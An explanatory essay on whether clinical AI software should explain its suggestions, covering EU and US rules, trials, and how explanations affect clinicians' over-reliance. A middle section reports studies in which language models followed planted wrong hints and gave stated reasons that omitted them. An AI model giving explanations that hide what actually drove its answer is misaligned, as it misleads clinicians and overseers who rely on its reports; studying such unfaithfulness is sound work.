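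Article 14, on human oversight, is more relevant to the nurse. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output and override it. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not require a licence, so a community health worker with suitable training could qualify. Authority matters because fear of blame is one cause of over-reliance. The Act requires effective oversight but sets no minimum share of wrong suggestions that people must catch.

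Article 86 gives patients a limited right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a system whose use is listed as high-risk in an annex to the Act, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the patient considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The annex includes emergency triage and decisions by public authorities on who is eligible for health services, but not ordinary diagnosis and treatment. A mother therefore could not use Article 86 to ask why an app suggested amoxicillin. A patient whom triage software gave low priority might be able to request an explanation, but only after the decision had been made.

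None of these duties yet applies to clinical software. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's article that month, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

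| Duty | Who benefits | Medical device software | Emergency triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency (Article 13) | The hospital or other deployer | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | The people overseeing the system | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |
| Explanation of a decision (Article 86) | The patient | No right unless the use is also listed | In practice, 2 December 2027 |

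The last date is an inference. The right applies only to high-risk systems, so it has little effect until the rules for those systems begin.

### Sources in American health records

A separate set of US rules once required electronic health record software to show where its advice came from. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies this software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals and doctors need certified software to earn some Medicare payments and avoid payment cuts. In 2024, 99 per cent of hospitals and 91 per cent of physicians reported having certified software, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

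Under the older rules, users could review four "source attributes" of a decision support tool. ONC's *Decision Support Interventions (DSI) and Predictive Models* (2023) lists these as the bibliographic citation, the developer, the funding source, and the release or revision date. In 2023 ONC proposed adding more, including whether a tool used demographic data, social circumstances or health assessments, according to *HTI-1 Proposed Rule Overview* (2023), a slide deck from the US medical informatics association AMIA. ONC also proposed further disclosures for predictive tools, which became known as "AI model cards". The expanded rules replaced the older ones at the start of 2025.

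In December 2025 ONC proposed to drop the model cards and related requirements, citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked the agency to keep the decision support rules unchanged.

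ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026. ONC removed only 14 of the 34 certification criteria it had proposed to remove, but it went ahead with the cuts to decision support requirements. From 28 December 2026, developers no longer have to support source attributes for any decision support, whether it uses a trained model or a published guideline. This ends both the requirements added in 2023 and the older requirement to let users see a citation and a revision date.

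Developers can choose to keep the displays, and hospitals can ask for them in contracts. Hospitals and clinicians objected that this shifts the work of vetting AI onto them, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), and ONC has indicated that it may return to AI oversight in a later rule. Certified software must still let users give feedback on suggestions that come from published evidence.

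ONC based its reasoning partly on developers' reports of low engagement among clinical users, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. These reports deserve some caution because they came from the companies that paid for compliance. They also concern information that is the same for every patient, such as citations and funding statements. A busy doctor has little reason to open these during a consultation, since they cannot reveal a mistyped age. Low engagement is therefore fair evidence against relying on general disclosures to catch misapplication, but much weaker evidence against a display that puts a child's own age and breathing rate beside the dose.

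## The case for testing software instead of explaining it

Critics of explanation would judge clinical software by how often its suggestions are right and whether patients do better with it. A nurse sees one child at a time and may never learn what happened to the child afterwards, whereas a trial can follow thousands of children to the end of treatment. If clinics with the app treat more children correctly in the trial, the nurse has a good reason to follow the app even without an explanation, and if they treat fewer correctly, explaining the suggestions won't make the app safe.

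On this view, inviting workers to judge each suggestion can do harm. The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals overestimate their own skill at diagnosis and prediction and undervalue statistical methods, which often do better. If an app is right for 95 of 100 children and a nurse rejects its suggestions for ten of them, at least five of those rejections are mistakes.

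### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

London made a fuller argument in 2019. People expect experts to explain their decisions because some experts can. A structural engineer can say why a bridge will stand because engineers understand the forces and materials very well. Doctors often understand less about why their treatments work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. They had good reason to use both because they could see that patients improved.

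Convincing theories have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer because they believed removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials proved them wrong. London concluded that when doctors don't understand the underlying causes, careful testing matters more than explanation, and that choosing a simpler but less accurate model can lead to deaths.

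He wanted regulators to treat software much as they treat drugs, approving it for specific tasks on which developers had shown it to be accurate. Developers would look for the conditions under which it fails, compare it with standard care in trials, and keep auditing it in use.

Rich Caruana and colleagues described a well-known pneumonia case that tests this position. They reported that a neural network (a type of trained model) ranked patients with asthma as less likely than others to die of pneumonia. The hospital data did show this, but only because doctors usually sent those patients straight to intensive care. Caruana's group therefore preferred a less accurate model because they could see and correct how it handled asthma. London replied that the network was right about the risk of death under existing care, and that the mistake would be using it for another task, such as deciding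 who needs intensive care.

That seems correct, but a hospital would still need a way to discover the error. A test against past records would have confirmed the network's predictions. A trial that let the network choose whom to admit might have exposed the problem, but only by endangering the asthma patients it turned away. Anyone who could read the model's weight for asthma could have questioned it before such a trial.

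### Reasons calculated afterwards

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam raised the more technical objection that current explanation methods cannot justify a decision about an individual patient. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) cites them on the danger of misplaced trust, when a display makes a model seem to reason like a person although it may rely on a crude shortcut. Ghassemi still thinks explanations can help people audit and monitor a system to find its flaws and biases, according to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a talk she gave.

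The objection concerns the calculation developers run after a trained model produces a score, to estimate what influenced it. For an image, the result is usually a heat map that colours the most influential areas, while for a patient record it is a list of factors with a number beside each.

SHAP, a popular way of making such lists, compares the patient with reference patients. It switches the inputs one at a time from the reference values to the patient's own, in every possible order, and averages the change in score that each input causes. Suppose a model has learned WHO's breathing thresholds perfectly. The 10-month-old's age is entered as 14 months, so the model classifies 44 breaths a minute as fast breathing, and a developer uses SHAP to explain why.

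| Reference child | Credit to breathing rate | Credit to age |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months old, 36 breaths a minute | Half | Half |
| 24 months old, 36 breaths a minute | All | None |

With the younger reference child, neither change is enough alone, because a rate of 44 is normal at 10 months and 36 is normal at 14 months. Whichever input is changed second gets all the credit, so averaging over both orders gives each input half. With the older child, 44 is already fast and the change of age makes no difference. Both lists are calculated correctly, but the second would show the nurse that age had no influence, even though the mistyped age caused the mistake. Neither would show her the threshold of 40. Developers normally average over many reference patients, but the result still depends on which patients they choose.

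Heat maps have problems of their own. *Deep learning saliency maps do not accurately highlight diagnostically relevant regions* (2021) found that Grad-CAM, the most common method for making them, performed poorly for ten conditions on chest X-rays. The heat maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease, according to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. This is limited evidence that the maps misrepresent the model, because a map that misses the diseased area could accurately show that the model relied on the wrong area. But a recent review, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, lists instability and limited fidelity to the model's logic among the failings of such methods.

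Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, but argue that they can still help clinicians understand how a system behaves, make better decisions with it and justify those decisions. This is plausible for general patterns. A nurse who sees hundreds of lists may learn that the model depends heavily on breathing rate. The argument is weaker for an individual child, because the approximation may fail in exactly the case where the suggestion is wrong.

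### Whether an LLM's reason produced its answer

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that researchers cannot detect unfaithfulness by marking the text against a checklist, because an LLM can give a correct reason that did not lead to its answer. Researchers have to change the input and see whether the answer changes.

Afolabi and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In one experiment they added a line to each question that named a wrong option as the correct answer. ChatGPT chose that option in 74 per cent of cases, Claude in 80 per cent and Gemini in 85 per cent, and the models' accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the added line in about half of the cases, while the other two models'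 explanations almost never did.

In a clinic, the hint might be a wrong diagnosis in a referral letter. An LLM could adopt the diagnosis and justify it with the child's cough and breathing rate. A nurse who checked both would find them accurate but wouldn't know that the diagnosis came from the letter. The experiment probably exaggerates the danger, though, because developers train these models to follow instructions, and a hint that flatly states the answer is close to an instruction. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also disputes the scoring, arguing that an explanation can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

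In a second experiment, which used no hints, the researchers asked each model for up to five reasoning steps, each with a quotation from the question. They then blacked out the quoted words one step at a time and asked again. This changed the answer for only about 10 per cent of the steps. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a similar test of six models, most of them smaller or older, on 150 questions. Removing a cited clinical concept changed the answer 23 per cent of the time.

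The models did not necessarily invent the other 77 or 90 per cent. If a child has both fast breathing and chest indrawing, either sign is enough for pneumonia under WHO's booklet, so removing one leaves the classification unchanged. A perfectly faithful rule trace that listed both would therefore score zero on this test. Afolabi and colleagues concede that removing single steps gives only a lower bound on their influence. Bolla and colleagues found that correct answers depended on a smaller share of the cited concepts than wrong answers did (21 against 40 per cent). They suspect that the models used shortcuts, but the same effect may explain the result, since easy questions may contain several clues that each suffice.

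Many recent models write out a long working text before the final answer, but clinical software would normally show a nurse only the final answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 freely downloadable models hints on 498 general and scientific questions. When a hint had changed the answer, a keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87 per cent of the working texts but only 29 per cent of the final answers.

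The most favourable evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with a similar case. They tested 18 models on seven sets of data, three of them medical. A model would decide, for instance, whether a patient had heart disease and explain why. Other LLMs then predicted its decision about a patient who differed in at most two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

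gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 80 per cent of the time without explanations and 86 per cent with them, the gain is 6 points out of a possible 20, or 30 per cent. On this measure, the models scored between 11 and 37 per cent. Their explanations also helped more than ones written by a different model that gave the same answer, so they carried some information about the particular model beyond plausible medicine. But 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations misled all five predicting models. Mayne and colleagues warn that a good average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst cases.

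An LLM's stated reason is therefore some evidence of how it reached its answer, but it is too unreliable for a nurse to treat as an accurate record. The objection from Ghassemi and her co-authors is strong in this case.

### What a coded rule avoids and an average hides

The objection is much weaker against coded guidelines, because a rule trace by design shows the rules the software actually applied. Developers can lose this advantage, for example by asking an LLM to rewrite the trace in friendlier language. They can also extend it with a method Young describes, in which an LLM turns a question into a short program and a computer runs the program to get the answer, so the steps shown are the steps taken. This method suits structured tasks like applying a threshold, but not open-ended ones.

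London's argument also applies less to rules than it might appear to. He was mainly criticising the demand to know why a treatment or a prediction works, which a rule trace doesn't explain. A doctor can prescribe lithium without knowing how it acts on the brain, but she needs to know which patients it is for and whether her patient is one of them. A nurse needs the same kind of information to notice that a dose is for a child over 12 months. London's own proposal depends on such limits, since approval for a specific task protects patients only if somebody notices when a case falls outside it.

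She cannot learn that from average performance. If a trial of the pneumonia app included 2,000 children, of whom 20 had previously had a severe reaction to penicillin, the app could suggest amoxicillin for all 20 and still be right for 99 per cent of the children. If the trial enrolled only children under five, it would not show how well the app works for a six-year-old. If research staff checked every entry, the result would not reflect a clinic where tired workers mistype ages. London recognised that clinic patients often differ from those in trials and that doctors have to make judgements beyond the tested evidence.

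Supporters of testing can answer that these are faults in the trial. A better trial would include children with allergies, report their results separately and let ordinary workers enter the data. The developers could then add a question about allergy, block the rule after the fifth birthday and ask for a date of birth instead of an age. These changes would protect every child, including those whose nurse never reads an explanation, and they are better than displaying the reason for a suggestion when somebody has foreseen the fault. They help less when the mother mentions groundnuts and no developer thought of choking, because only the nurse hears her.

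### When a true reason persuades

Supporters of testing also reply that even a faithful explanation, such as a rule trace, may persuade a worker to accept a wrong suggestion. *To explain or not to explain?* cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise.

Santa Clara University's *Beyond Explainability* describes a mistake by IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments. For a patient whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, the program recommended a chemotherapy drug used only when cancer has spread there, and cited a study showing that the drug was effective. The study was real, but the doctor needed to know whether the drug suited this patient, and evidence that it works in others could only make the recommendation look stronger. The mistake was obvious in this case, but a less experienced reader might have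 found the citation convincing.

A rule trace can mislead in a similar way, because a nurse can read a faithful trace without comparing it with the patient. In the trace for the child with the mistyped age, all the lines agree with each other, so a nurse who reads them without looking at the vaccination card has more reason to hand over the tablets than she had before.

So the rejoinder refutes the claim that faithful reasons are safe in themselves. It does not show that workers would do better without them, because test results can persuade too. A nurse who hears that the app was right for 99 per cent of children in a trial has a good reason to accept its next suggestion, even if that suggestion is wrong. If the app has used the wrong age, the trace at least shows her that age.

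## The case for explanations that workers can check

To catch a wrong age in a rule trace, a nurse has to compare it with the child's vaccination card, and she is more likely to do so if it takes only a few seconds. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue more generally, in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the suggestion, and that verifying must take less effort than working out the answer alone. An account of how the software reached its suggestion may help developers find faults, but it often doesn't help the user tell whether the suggestion is right.

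### Mazes and film reviews

The main example is a program that decides whether a maze has a route to the exit. If it only answers yes, the user has to solve the maze herself or trust the answer. If it also draws the route, she can check whether it crosses a wall.

A program that classifies film reviews is harder to check. It might call a review positive and highlight the praise for the special effects, even though the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. The highlights may accurately show which words influenced the program, but they save the user no work because she has to read the whole review to find the mistake. A list of the factors that influenced a trained model has the same weakness. A rule trace is more like the drawn route, because the nurse can check each line against the card, the child or the booklet.

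Fok and Weld sorted 29 tests from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed this kind of check. In all five where it did, the person and the software together did better than either alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did as well when they saw only the software's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the tests themselves when the results were already public. Only one test involved a clinical decision, the treatment of sepsis, and its explanations did not allow a check.

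The theory also implies that faithfulness matters less than it seemed to in the dispute over LLMs. The numerical weights of a large model are perfectly faithful, but nobody could use them to check a dose. Conversely, suppose an LLM suggests amoxicillin and gives "14 months, 44 breaths, fast from 40" as its reason. Even if those facts played no part in producing the suggestion, the nurse can still notice that the age is wrong. However, she can't be sure that correcting the age will correct the suggestion, as she could with a coded rule.

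A worker who finds a fault in an explanation still has to work out the right answer. A drawn route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no exit, and an explanation that gives the wrong age for a child doesn't prove that the child needs no antibiotic. Fok and Weld give the example of software that is right only 10 per cent of the time but whose mistakes everyone can spot. Someone who is right 80 per cent of the time without it would be right 82 per cent of the time with it, and someone who is right half the time would reach 55 per cent.

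### Five experiments on the cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested the idea with 731 people recruited online. Participants solved mazes with four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested an exit for each. The AI was right 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent that people managed alone in pilot tests. When it was wrong, its route went through a wall. The researchers varied how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow, and how much a right answer paid.

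| What the researchers varied | People | Effect on over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Maze size, with or without a drawn route | 340 | The route reduced it in large mazes, with no clear effect in small or medium ones |
| Route drawn on the maze or written out as "left, up, right" | 340 | Lower with the drawn route |
| How plainly the drawing exposed a crossed wall | 286 | Zero when the route turned blue after the wall |
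| Payment of 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze | 114 | Lower with the larger payment |
| Pay that people would give up to get an explanation | 76 | Not the outcome here; people gave up more in harder mazes and for drawn routes |

Some participants are counted in more than one row because the second and third experiments reused results from the first. The written route contained the same information as the drawn one, but people shown the written route accepted about as many wrong answers as people given no explanation. This suggests that printing a threshold beside the breathing rate in a clinical tool could help health workers catch wrong suggestions, even where a paragraph containing the same two numbers does not.

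The evidence has some weak points. The researchers predicted that the drawn route would also help in medium mazes, but it did not. The estimated reduction in large mazes, 1.74 (95 per cent interval 0.89 to 2.76), is in units of a statistical model, not percentage points. The figure of zero comes from 15 people who each saw about three wrong suggestions. Vasconcelos and colleagues also began two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages, but stopped them early when the effect looked small and did not report the results. They suspect that the passages were too easy to skim for the explanation to save any effort. That fits the theory, but reading a passage is more like reading a patient's notes than solving a maze is.

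Errors are also easier to see in a maze because the wall is on the screen, whereas "14 months" looks wrong only to someone who has seen the card or asked the mother. The pneumonia rule may be closer to a small maze than a large one, since a nurse who has counted the breaths can look up the threshold in the booklet about as quickly as she can read a trace. The trace should save her more work when a rule has many conditions, such as the rule for a wheezing child who may need the inhaler trial.

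### What a check is worth

A simple model shows when a worker gains from checking a suggestion:

(1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* > *c*

As before, *p* is the share of suggestions that are right, so 1 − *p* is the chance that this one is wrong. *d* is the chance that the check reveals a wrong suggestion, *L* is the loss from the error, and *c* is the effort of the check. *L* and *c* have to be in the same units, and the worker's time is a convenient choice. The numbers below are invented and based on the assumption that a clinic would give up an hour of a nurse's time to prevent one wrong treatment.

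| | Ten-second explanation | Three-minute explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the suggestion is wrong | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that the check reveals it | 50% | 50% |
| Cost of the error | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Expected gain | 90 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Cost of the check | 10 seconds | 180 seconds |
| Net result | 80 seconds gained | 90 seconds lost |

If the nurse sees forty patients a day, two will get a wrong suggestion and the check will reveal one of them. Catching that error takes less than seven minutes with the short explanation and two hours with the long one. Even if the long explanation revealed every error, it would only break even. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, recorded a median consultation of 11 minutes in Kenyan clinics, so a three-minute explanation would take up more than a quarter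 of the consultation.

Checking becomes less worthwhile as the software becomes more accurate. If only one suggestion in 200 is wrong, checking saves an expected nine seconds, so even the ten-second check takes longer than it saves. Fok and Weld think it is reasonable to accept advice from a source that is more likely to be right than you are, even when the advice turns out to be wrong, so they would not blame the nurse for skipping the check. But she may not know how often the software is wrong in her clinic, and a long run of good suggestions can make her underestimate its error rate.

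The model also leaves out the harm a check can do. Suppose checking leads the nurse to reject one right suggestion in 50, and each mistake also wastes an hour. The average loss is then 68 seconds per patient, which removes most of the gain from the ten-second check. An explanation therefore has to help her recognize right suggestions as well as wrong ones.

The child suffers if an error is missed, while the nurse and the patients still waiting bear the delay that checking causes. People in the maze experiments accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more for right ones, so a nurse who gets no credit for catching an error may check less than the clinic would want.

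The model predicts more over-reliance when workers are short of time, because each second is then more valuable. The clinical evidence is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, found that automation bias was no more frequent under time pressure, although it may have been more severe. The bias occurred in only about 7 per cent of cases, which may be too few to detect a difference in frequency.

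### Prompts that make workers think before accepting

Even an easy check helps only if the worker makes it. Designers can add a prompt, often called a cognitive forcing function, that interrupts quick acceptance. Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret such prompts as making it take more effort to rely on the software without checking. Some systems do the opposite and make accepting a suggestion quicker than rejecting it, because only a rejection requires a reason.

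One design would have the nurse record her own judgement, "cough or cold" or "pneumonia", before the app showed its classification. If she has the 10-month-old in mind and knows the threshold for that age, she will choose "cough or cold", and her disagreement with the app will give her a reason to look at the trace. But if she depends on the app for the threshold, her first answer will be a guess.

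The software can also prompt her to confirm a key input. With a coded rule, it can identify the inputs that matter by rerunning the rule with different values. For this child, rerunning the rule would show that 44 breaths a minute is normal from 2 months up to 12 months of age. The software could then display "This result depends on the child being at least 12 months old. Check the date of birth." This message directs her to the one wrong line in the trace.

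Another approach is to show evidence against the suggestion. Fok and Weld describe software that lays out the evidence for and against several options and leaves the choice to the user. Their separate example of a maze suggests why this might help. The task is to find the nearest of three exits. They expect a route to one exit to be of little use, but routes to all three would let the user compare them. For the child with a cough, the screen could list the reasons for "pneumonia" and, next to them under "cough or cold", the absence of chest indrawing and the normal range for a younger child.

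Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three prompts in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replaced it with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI gave correct suggestions for 75 per cent of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. The prompts made others answer before seeing the advice, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. None of the prompts asked people to confirm an input or showed them evidence against the suggestion.

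| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Explanation with a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The prompts clearly reduced over-reliance, but people who had them still did much worse on meals the AI got wrong than people with no AI. The three prompts did not differ significantly from one another. They also did not significantly improve accuracy over all meals, which implies that people with prompts did slightly worse when the AI was right. The rounded averages suggest that accuracy on those meals was about 67 per cent with prompts and 72 per cent without. With software that was right 95 per cent of the time, the same behaviour would lower overall accuracy from about 69 to 65 per cent.

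The prompts were also somewhat unpopular. Participants found the designs with prompts more complex, and those who rated a design less favourably tended to do better when the AI was wrong. But the average difference in how much people wanted to use the system was small (3.62 against 3.78 out of 5) and not statistically significant. People who said they enjoy demanding mental work showed a clearer dislike. They were less trusting of the designs with prompts and less keen to use them, although they benefited most from them.

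### Trials with clinicians

Recent trials with clinicians have been less encouraging. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers call them all physicians, but 38 per cent were final-year medical students. Half saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording, and half had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy as 96 per cent, but it was right for 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, 60 per cent of the second ten, 50 per cent of the third ten and none of the last ten.

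Answering before seeing the AI's suggestion did not improve performance overall. In the last block, where every suggestion was wrong, participants who answered first rejected 52 per cent of them, while those who saw the AI's answer first rejected 65 per cent. This is weak evidence that answering first did harm, because each group had only 24 people and the block deliberately mismatched sound and picture. It is still a poor result for a design meant to catch errors. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards, without being asked directly, that the AI had become less reliable.

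As the AI got worse, the participants who answered first became less sure of their unassisted answers, even though those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that these participants doubted themselves more than they doubted the AI. The AI gave them a verdict of "normal" or "abnormal" without a reason they could check, so those who disagreed with it could only listen again. A prompt can make a worker notice a disagreement, but she needs something she can verify in order to settle it. Fok and Weld likewise expect prompts to work better with explanations that are easy to check.

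*From Tool to Teammate* describes a randomised trial in which clinicians used a customised LLM as either a first or a second opinion. The first-opinion group diagnosed better than clinicians with conventional resources by 9.9 percentage points and the second-opinion group by 6.8, but the difference between the two LLM groups was not significant. The trial measured overall diagnostic performance, which can improve even if clinicians catch no more of the LLM's errors. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three kinds of prompt failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants. The prompts were least effective for people who dislike demanding mental work.

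### Extra work and clicking through

Critics object that prompts take up busy workers' time and that workers will learn to dismiss them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can add mental load and reduce performance and trust. *Who Does What* cites research in which prompts made automation bias worse, and mentions alert fatigue, in which doctors see so many warnings that they stop paying attention.

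The model supports this objection. If the nurse taps "yes" to "Is the child 14 months old?" without looking, *d* is zero and the time spent on the prompt is wasted. The record will also show that she confirmed the age, so she could be blamed. Having to enter the date of birth would make her look at the vaccination card, but if the form collected that date at the start, the prompt would be unnecessary. Prompts are more useful for problems that a better form cannot prevent, such as a breath count that needs repeating because the child was crying.

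Buçinca and colleagues propose showing prompts only in the small fraction of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. Suppose the nurse sees a prompt only when a small change in one input would alter the suggestion, which is true for eight of the forty patients, and one of the day's two errors is among those eight. The chance of an error for each of these patients is then 12.5 per cent, and the expected gain from a check rises to 3 minutes 45 seconds, so even the three-minute explanation would be worth reading. The other error would get no prompt, which is a reason to keep the ten-second trace on the screen for all forty patients.

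Prompts could also make workers reject more good advice, which may already be a common problem. In the Kenyan trial, an LLM read what the clinician had documented and raised a red alert if it detected a serious problem, so the clinician's judgement came first. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92 per cent of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 20 per cent of cases, partly in 57 per cent and not at all in 23 per cent, and the experts considered only 28 per cent of their decisions clinically justified. Agweyu and colleagues were not testing prompts, and the figures don't show whether the clinicians read the alerts carefully. But in clinics like these, a prompt that only made workers more suspicious of the software could do more harm than good.

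## Do explanations help clinicians reject wrong suggestions?

To answer this question, an experiment has to show some clinicians a suggestion with an explanation, show others the same suggestion without one, and report the results for right and wrong suggestions separately. Most of the experiments that come close to this design used trained models to read X-rays or answer exam questions, and their results conflict.

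### Heat maps from a biased model

In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an early test of regulators' hopes, with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients. The participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. They judged two patients without AI and six with an AI model's predictions. For three of those six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model, for example by making it predict pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. About half of the participants also saw a heat map with each prediction.

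| Change from 73% accuracy without AI | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased models' heat maps revealed the fault by highlighting features such as low bone density, a sign of age, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. The heat maps recovered only about two of the eleven percentage points of accuracy lost, with a 95 per cent interval from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The trial therefore did not show that heat maps help against a biased model, but it did not rule out a useful benefit.

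Jabbour's interpretation was that clinicians have to understand an explanation before they can use it. Even an explanation they understand may not help them reach the right diagnosis. A bright patch over the ribs shows a doctor that the model relied on the wrong part of the image, but it doesn't show whether the patient has pneumonia, and an 80-year-old with respiratory failure may well have it. Once the doctor discards the prediction, she has to make the diagnosis alone, so she can expect her accuracy to return to about 73 per cent at best.

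### Written reasons for chest X-rays

Heat maps were the usual explanation for image models at the time. Software now often produces written explanations, and *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared the two. The study recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant looked at 80 X-rays. For each one, the AI suggested a single finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant answered "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present". A quarter of the suggestions came with no explanation, a quarter with a heat map, a quarter with a written reason and a quarter with both. The researchers told participants that they were using four different AI models, but every suggestion came from the same classifier, which was right 70 per cent of the time.

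Across all the X-rays, the type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy. But when the suggestion was wrong, participants did 6.2 points worse with a written reason than with a heat map, and 7.3 points worse than with the two together. They ranked written reasons first and heat maps last, below no explanation at all, and thought the heat map model was 17 per cent less accurate than the one that wrote sentences.

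Written reasons seem to have made people more likely to agree with the AI in general. Participants agreed with it 67.3 per cent of the time when it gave a written reason, against an average of 63.8 per cent in the other conditions. This helped them when the AI was right but its explanation was poor. In those cases, they did 6.6 points better with a written reason than with a heat map.

Kayser and colleagues also asked three radiologists to rate how much of each explanation was medically correct. When the AI's suggestion was wrong but its explanation was largely correct, participants given a written explanation were 10.1 per cent more likely to agree with the AI than participants given no explanation.

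That finding matters for guideline software because a misapplied suggestion can have true reasons. Every line of the rule trace is correct for the child who once reacted badly to penicillin, whereas the mistyped age makes one line false. The study's results were more encouraging when the explanation was as good or bad as the advice, with sound reasons for a right suggestion or visibly poor ones for a wrong suggestion. With text and a heat map together, such explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation. But the participants could see the X-ray and judge whether a reason was poor, while a nurse can tell that "14 months" is false only if she looks at the vaccination card.

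### Medical students choosing a drug

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, studied a treatment decision, which is closer to the choice of amoxicillin. In their study, 257 senior medical students in China each read 15 exam-style cases and judged which of five drugs was right, for a total of 3,855 decisions. OpenAI's GPT-4o recommended a drug for each case and was right about 73 per cent of the time. Without help, the students had answered 62 per cent of similar questions correctly.

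Half of the students saw only the recommendation, and half also saw the model's reasons. Students divided 100 points among the five drugs before seeing the advice and again afterward, and their pay depended on the result. "Accuracy" here means the average share of points given to the right drug.

| Accuracy after the advice | Without reasons | With reasons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
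| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

The wrong advice did much of the harm on its own. When students received it without reasons, they put only 14 points on the right drug. Adding reasons lowered that by a third.

The worst losses came when students had started with the right answer and the AI then recommended a wrong drug. They kept an average of 35.7 points on the right drug when the AI gave no reasons and 21.3 when it did. The students could have caught these errors, since they had just given the right answer themselves. Reasons helped most when a student's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, raising accuracy from 74.6 to 88.4 per cent.

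Khanna and colleagues think this happens because an LLM writes equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers, and readers take fluency as a sign that the answer is right. This explanation is an assumption in their mathematical model, though it fits the results. The reasons also made students more confident when the AI was wrong, which in a clinic could make them less likely to ask a colleague.

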